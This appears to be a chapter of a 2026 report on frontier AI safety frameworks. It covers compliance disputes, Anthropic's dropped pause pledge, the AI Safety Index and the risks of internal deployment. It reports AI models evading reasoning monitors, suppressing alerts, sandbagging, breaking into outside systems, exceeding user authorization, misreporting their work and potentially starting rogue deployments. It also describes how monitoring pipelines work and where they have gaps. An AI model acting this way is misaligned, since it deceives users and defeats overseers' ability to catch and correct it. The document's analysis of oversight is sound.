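OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. To prevent misuse, it relied first on training the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, in this case with cyberattacks.

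An attacker can try many times, so a refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. OpenAI added classifiers, set stricter limits on suspicious accounts, and restricted who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

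To test what Astra might do on its own, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also deployed an automated monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools and can pause or end a task. The monitor does not approve each action in advance, so harm can happen before it intervenes.

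Monitoring had also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning much better than Sol. When told to follow a rule such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase in this ability before release, but did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. In OpenAI's own sabotage tests, monitors that saw only the reasoning missed much more than monitors that also saw the actions. A specialised monitor that saw everything missed almost nothing, but Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent alert.

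OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because these failures occurred when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, and because Astra behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. The weakness of this argument is that monitoring is supposed to protect people if the alignment tests are wrong. A model that behaved well only when tested would pass those tests, and monitoring is most needed to catch that kind of model.

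The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the basis of a fuller, confidential report, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Why thresholds are hard to apply

Astra's cyber abilities were strong enough to make its rating fairly clear. Thresholds are harder to apply when the evidence places a model closer to them.

Once a model gets nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to identify High cyber ability and may retire two of its four tests for High biological ability. New tests need new threshold scores, which are partly guesswork. In one new test, a model must predict how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice difficult. Astra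 scored 0.40.

The result can also depend on how testers count refusals. OpenAI has a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly. If refusals count as correct, on the assumption that the model knew the answers it withheld, its score is 90%. OpenAI used the second figure and treated Astra as High in biology.

Another problem is elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability. Better prompts, better software or more time can reveal abilities that a simpler test misses. Astra would have failed OpenAI's browser test if the company had stopped it after a day. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely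 that it had missed much (Anthropic, 2026, policy version history). Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. If Astra tried this covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the test doesn't show whether it tends to sandbag. But its ability to do so weakens any later conclusion that a model is safe because it scored badly.

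A model can pass good tests and still be unsafe. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. If people then gave it a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but they may not, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to say that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

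Developers can treat a model as having reached a threshold until they can show that it has not. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. A stricter approach is to require an argument, often called a safety case, that the model will not cause serious harm. Either approach can be expensive, which gives a company a reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

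Anthropic gave that incentive as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. If a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and deployment. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

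Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

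| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of every three; widens the exception for rivals' behaviour |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring the current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
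| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest and consists mostly of protections that already exist. The second includes security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, which Anthropic had committed to under the old policy. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it, but it now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals raise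 theirs or if it has a clear lead.

#### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the change in an essay. He argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to find that a model had not reached a threshold, because declaring that it had would require the company to adopt very burdensome safeguards or even pause. He said this could mislead the public about the risk.

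A decision made two weeks before the rewrite shows how this could happen. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to produce a detailed argument about the risks of misaligned behaviour once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The judgement may well have been right, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had been influenced by what the policy would have required if it had decided otherwise. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

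Karnofsky's other main argument was that a pause by Anthropic alone could make the world less safe, because the total risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If one developer paused, its rivals would continue and most of the risk would remain. If that developer was more careful than the others, a less careful one would take its place at the front. It alone would lose revenue, influence and access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research. Karnofsky thought that laws strong enough to bind every developer looked unlikely.

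The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, its safety research does more good than its part in the race does harm, and its rivals would carry on as before if it paused. Williams and Freund question the last assumption. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. Every developer that considers itself more responsible than the rest can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

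OpenAI's delays in August show that a leading company can hold back some of its training for weeks and still release a leading model. They provide little evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which is closer to what Karnofsky's argument is about.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

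#### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public criticism and perhaps action by regulators. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

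They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the promise to pause and then used the exception, it would have an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They thought it was better for the company to admit what it would not do. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match more effective ones at rival companies if the cost was similar.

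They also valued the new documents. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists specific safety goals, though Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security.

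Anthropic has replaced a promise to act with a promise to explain its decisions in these documents, so their value depends on whether readers can trust them. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports Anthropic had heavily redacted. Two months later, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

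## Have developers kept their own release rules?

A frontier safety framework protects people only if the company follows it, and the company usually judges its own compliance. The Midas Project, a campaign group, keeps a public record of changes to these policies and of apparent violations. Gallagher sets out the group's charges against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The charges differ in kind, since a company can break a rule, read it so narrowly that it does not apply, rewrite it, or follow a rule that was too weak to begin with.

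### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber tests.

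Under OpenAI's framework, a High cyber rating calls for security, protection against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from doing harm on its own, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that the rating alone triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had not met it.

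OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction (long-range autonomy). A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that the company's experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The spokesperson was also confident that OpenAI had complied with SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

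The rule concerns use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public did not in itself breach it. But staff were already using the model. An automated system monitored all internal use of Codex, although it checked the model's work only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring was not adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It therefore claimed only that the standard did not apply, not that it had met the standard.

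The sentence stating the requirement does not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed. The next column of the same table gives OpenAI's reading some support. It lists the dangers that the safeguards address, and the only one that involves a model acting on its own arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

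Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence that the model lacked this autonomy was weak. The company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Its system card also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Because those testers were cyber experts, this does not prove that the model could run an attack alone, but it counts against OpenAI's claim.

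Under the framework, a developer can show that its safeguards are sufficient by showing that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously. OpenAI could have made that case in a safeguards report, and its Safety Advisory Group would have had to judge it. Instead, OpenAI treated the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason that no report was needed, and it published this interpretation on the day of the release.

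The wording of the documents favours the critics' interpretation, but the documents do not prove a breach. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading became harder to rely on in July, when two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems after reportedly working on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He and others also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, which should have halted their development. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels" and the break-in might not have shown that. OpenAI did not say whether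 the models met the definition, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems in science and engineering. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced the update for AI Ultra subscribers and through the Gemini API. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, according to 9to5Google (2026). Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had assessed for severe risks in November 2025, had scored 31.1%.

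Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a new risk assessment for a later version of a model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It also allowed Google to skip steps if an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". Google published no new assessment with the Deep Think update. When the Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also done additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

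A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swagath (2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for those seven days, while Google pointed to the evaluation of that model's predecessor. The scores support this inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think, so most of the improvement probably came from a better underlying model rather than from Deep Think itself.

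The duty to reassess would still apply even if Gemini 3.1 Pro is "based on Gemini 3 Pro", as its model card says, because the rule was written for later versions of the same model. Google could cite that description in response, and it would make the spokesperson's first statement less misleading.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model reached none of the Critical Capability Levels. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Google's threshold for looking more closely at cyberattack ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks, but Deep Think did not add to this ability. On a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and a human baseline of 1. It also solved three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, which measure whether a model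 understands its own situation.

Google therefore did reassess the model, and the results were mostly reassuring. The card does not give the test dates, so it is unclear whether Google finished the tests before 12 February. If it did, it kept the rule and was only slow to publish. If it relied on the November assessment until after the launch, it interpreted "still appropriate" very loosely for a model whose score had more than doubled.

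In April, Google changed the rule. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a better model needs reassessment only if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The older version gave this possibility as the reason for reassessing, not as a condition. The position Google first took in February would be easier to defend under the new wording.

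Although the rewrite was partly a retreat, it also added thresholds for less severe dangers and a procedure for checking whether a new version of a model has materially changed. A commentary on the rewritten framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises its risk management process as clearer.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a rule with a number in it. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. This test compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says when it has a reason to lie. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

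xAI's justification was that the model was designed for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is something to this, because MASK does not test programming. But people who use a coding agent depend on what it tells them about its work, such as whether the program passed its tests. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with agents.

If her account of the rule is complete and the rule had no exception for coding models, xAI broke it. That would be the clearest breach among the four cases, because the score was almost 22 points over the limit. A company that thinks a limit should cover only some of its models can state this before a model exceeds the limit.

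The limit was also lax, because it allowed xAI to release a model that lied in almost half of the test's cases. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking later passed with a lying rate of 49%.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes the new framework as vague and much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, Anthropic was legally bound by this document, and its more detailed promises remained voluntary.

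This did not break a rule. Even Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance, because the framework was "designed to be easy to pass". She objects that the company chose which rules would bind it. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its voluntary policy by dropping its promise to pause.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents. A company that faces penalties for departing from its published framework has good reason to include only what it is sure it can do. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies might make fewer of them. But readers can easily mistake the stricter policy for the one with legal force. OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

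Anthropic has also broken its own rules in small ways. In the October 2024 review that found gaps in its testing methods, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to some tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The public knows about them only because Anthropic looked for and published them, so counting admitted violations would make a more secretive company look better.

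### Different failures need different remedies

| Kind of failure | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 | Someone with the power to block a release that exceeds a limit |
| Reading a rule narrowly | OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex | An outside body that settles disputed wording before release |
| Rewriting a rule | Google's new condition for reassessment; Anthropic's dropped pause | Outside approval before a company weakens a rule |
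| Following a weak rule | Anthropic's compliance framework | Minimum standards that the company does not write |

An auditor could have caught xAI's breach by comparing two numbers. But an audit can do little when a rule requires almost nothing, which is why Gallagher thinks independent audits are not enough. She points to financial accounting, where companies do not write the rules they are audited against. The policy writer Dean Ball takes the opposing view that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

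Rewritten rules are the hardest to judge, because a framework has to change to stay current. OpenAI's 2025 revision added AI self-improvement to the abilities it tracks. It also dropped a promise not to release any model above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported, and allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. A change is more suspect when it loosens a rule the company has just struggled to meet.

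### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. According to Gallagher, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. OpenAI's next decision about an Astra model is evidence against the strongest version of that prediction.

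On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and that it sometimes acted without the user's permission.

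Jain said that developers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but that a persistent agent is more likely to go beyond what the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but worse at staying within its limits. Customers might well have preferred it for difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a finished model because of its behavior, not only its capabilities. The frameworks' thresholds mostly concern capabilities, so a model can fall below all of them and still delete a customer's files without permission or give a false account of what it did.

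The halted rollout is weaker evidence that OpenAI follows its written rules, because outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same bar to every model. Jain referred to a bar but did not give a score or say how far the model had missed it. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

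The circumstances also made restraint easier than usual. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier, so it already had a new model to sell. It was also under unusual pressure. Florida was asking a court to stop it from developing new models without additional safeguards, and the day after the announcement OpenAI apologised to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. This one decision does not show what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and it faced no outside scrutiny.

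A developer that withholds a model from the public may still let its staff use it. Barez also argued that training such a model to do better on the tests that exposed its fault may not remove the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement also holds in new situations.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

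A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide which indicators mattered most within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0. No company scored higher than a C+.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
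|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The Index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one place in the text. The C matches OpenAI's score, which is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

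The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also criticized all the developers' policies for making strict application optional when competitors do not do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But according to the Index, each did so on the condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

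The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The case of Grok Code Fast 1 fits this criticism.

The grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. The overall score also reflects matters such as watermarks, privacy and military contracts. Even the column for safety frameworks mainly measures the quality of the policies. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so they had no release rules of this kind to follow.

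The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company with poor safeguards from one that has good safeguards but discloses little about them. For example, the panel can see little of how companies protect their models from theft. A company graded on public documents therefore gets some credit for publishing them.

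The graders are experts, but some are also campaigners. The institute called for a pause in 2023, and the panel includes Russell and the founder of Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Differences of a few hundredths, such as that between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, probably mean nothing. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is harder to attribute to the choice of panel.

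The evidence also predates the year's most informative events. The panel had not seen the Hugging Face break-in, which might have lowered OpenAI's grade, or the August training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have raised it.

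## What are the risks of using a model inside the company first?

A company can use a model internally while withholding it from customers. In January 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that safety checks timed to public release can therefore come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares these checks with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. That timing suits products that mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger other people while only its developer has it.

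Someone could steal the model's parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards. This risk lasts for as long as the company stores the model, even if the company has ended the risks of public and internal use by stopping both.

Employees could also misuse the model, and testing it after they have access does not prevent that. METR added that the public probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such systems.

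The third danger is that the model itself might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR thought such a model could try to sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, which can stop customers from misusing them, but also to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It called for companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and for better security and monitoring, published policies on internal use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take precautions long before anyone uses their results, and METR thought AI developers should have to do the same.

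### What internal models do

The risks of internal use depend on what work the company gives the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the task instead, and includes any model that a developer uses for work such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. The second definition fits the risk better, because a model that can change its developer's training code can do harm that it couldn't do in a customer's chat window.

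By late 2026, agents were doing a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. People therefore remained central to research at OpenAI, but they used agents heavily. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

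Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff also reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, which they used before its release.

An agent needs access to do this work. OpenAI staff can give an internal model access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system may be able to launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Staff can sometimes also change the system's standing instructions, and some use "helpful-only" versions,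 which the developer has trained to comply with any request.

If an agent inside the company can call on other systems, edit the code they depend on and start training a new model, a review of its answers will miss much of what it has affected. Internal systems also change continuously rather than in numbered versions, so testers have no natural point at which to test them.

A model might distort the research it is helping with. Transformer describes how it could alter a few numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. This risk is the hardest to notice because nobody knows in advance what an experiment should find. The damage could also reach the public through later models, even if the company never released the one that caused it.

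### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR examined these risks directly in a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than particular models, it could repeat the assessment at intervals without waiting for a release.

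METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To judge what the agents were able to do, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their agents' work. One benchmark asked agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, agents could complete such tasks even when they would take a person weeks. They did best when their progress was easy to check, as in finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which an agent would need in order to hide from its own company.

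To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Cheating to finish a task is less alarming than plotting against developers, but an agent that will break rules to finish a task might also start other agents without permission if that helps.

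A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on whether anyone would notice. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems, so METR thought that reading their reasoning was likely to work as a safeguard. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a determined insider could get around it. METR thought current models would find that very hard, because they would have to plan it in writing that a monitor could read.

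METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

This reassurance may not last, because much of it depends on what the agents could not yet do. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. METR gathered its evidence nearly five months before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

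The terms of the pilot also limit what readers can conclude. Any company could have left without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

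These limits give no reason to doubt the report's main conclusion, which is unflattering to the companies and which they had no right to veto. The bigger problem is that readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, although that company might account for much of the risk.

### What companies require before internal use

Companies differ in what they require before their own staff can use a model widely. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about this in late 2025. OpenAI referred the institute to its framework's rule for Critical models. It did not mention the framework's safeguards for large-scale internal use of High models. Those safeguards became the subject of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute a few months later.

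Another company told the institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while a third said it required the same effort as for external use. One company completed its external safety tests before broad internal deployment, one completed only the tests for the most relevant dangers before it, and one completed its tests only afterwards. Two said they gave staff helpful-only models only for a limited time and for a legitimate research need.

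Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Mythos Preview before wide internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had asked for this kind of early check in 2025. Testers can run many tests in parallel in 24 hours, but they cannot complete a task as long as GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the July break-in. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which left out some work in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI described a new system with several stages:

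1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern.
4. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
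5. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model.

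By November, OpenAI could stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Under the August timetable, though, a pause could come up to an hour after a serious alert. The system works well against slow misbehaviour, such as an agent spending days looking for a way out, but protects less against an agent that already has access to something valuable and can misuse it in minutes. OpenAI keeps models in training off the live internet but gives internally deployed models broader access, relying more on alignment and live monitoring.

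OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. These guidelines would move a safety check earlier, to the stage where METR had said testing was missing. But they do not apply to internal deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

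Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though Chan did not name any. Chan added that the evaluations companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they have used a model.

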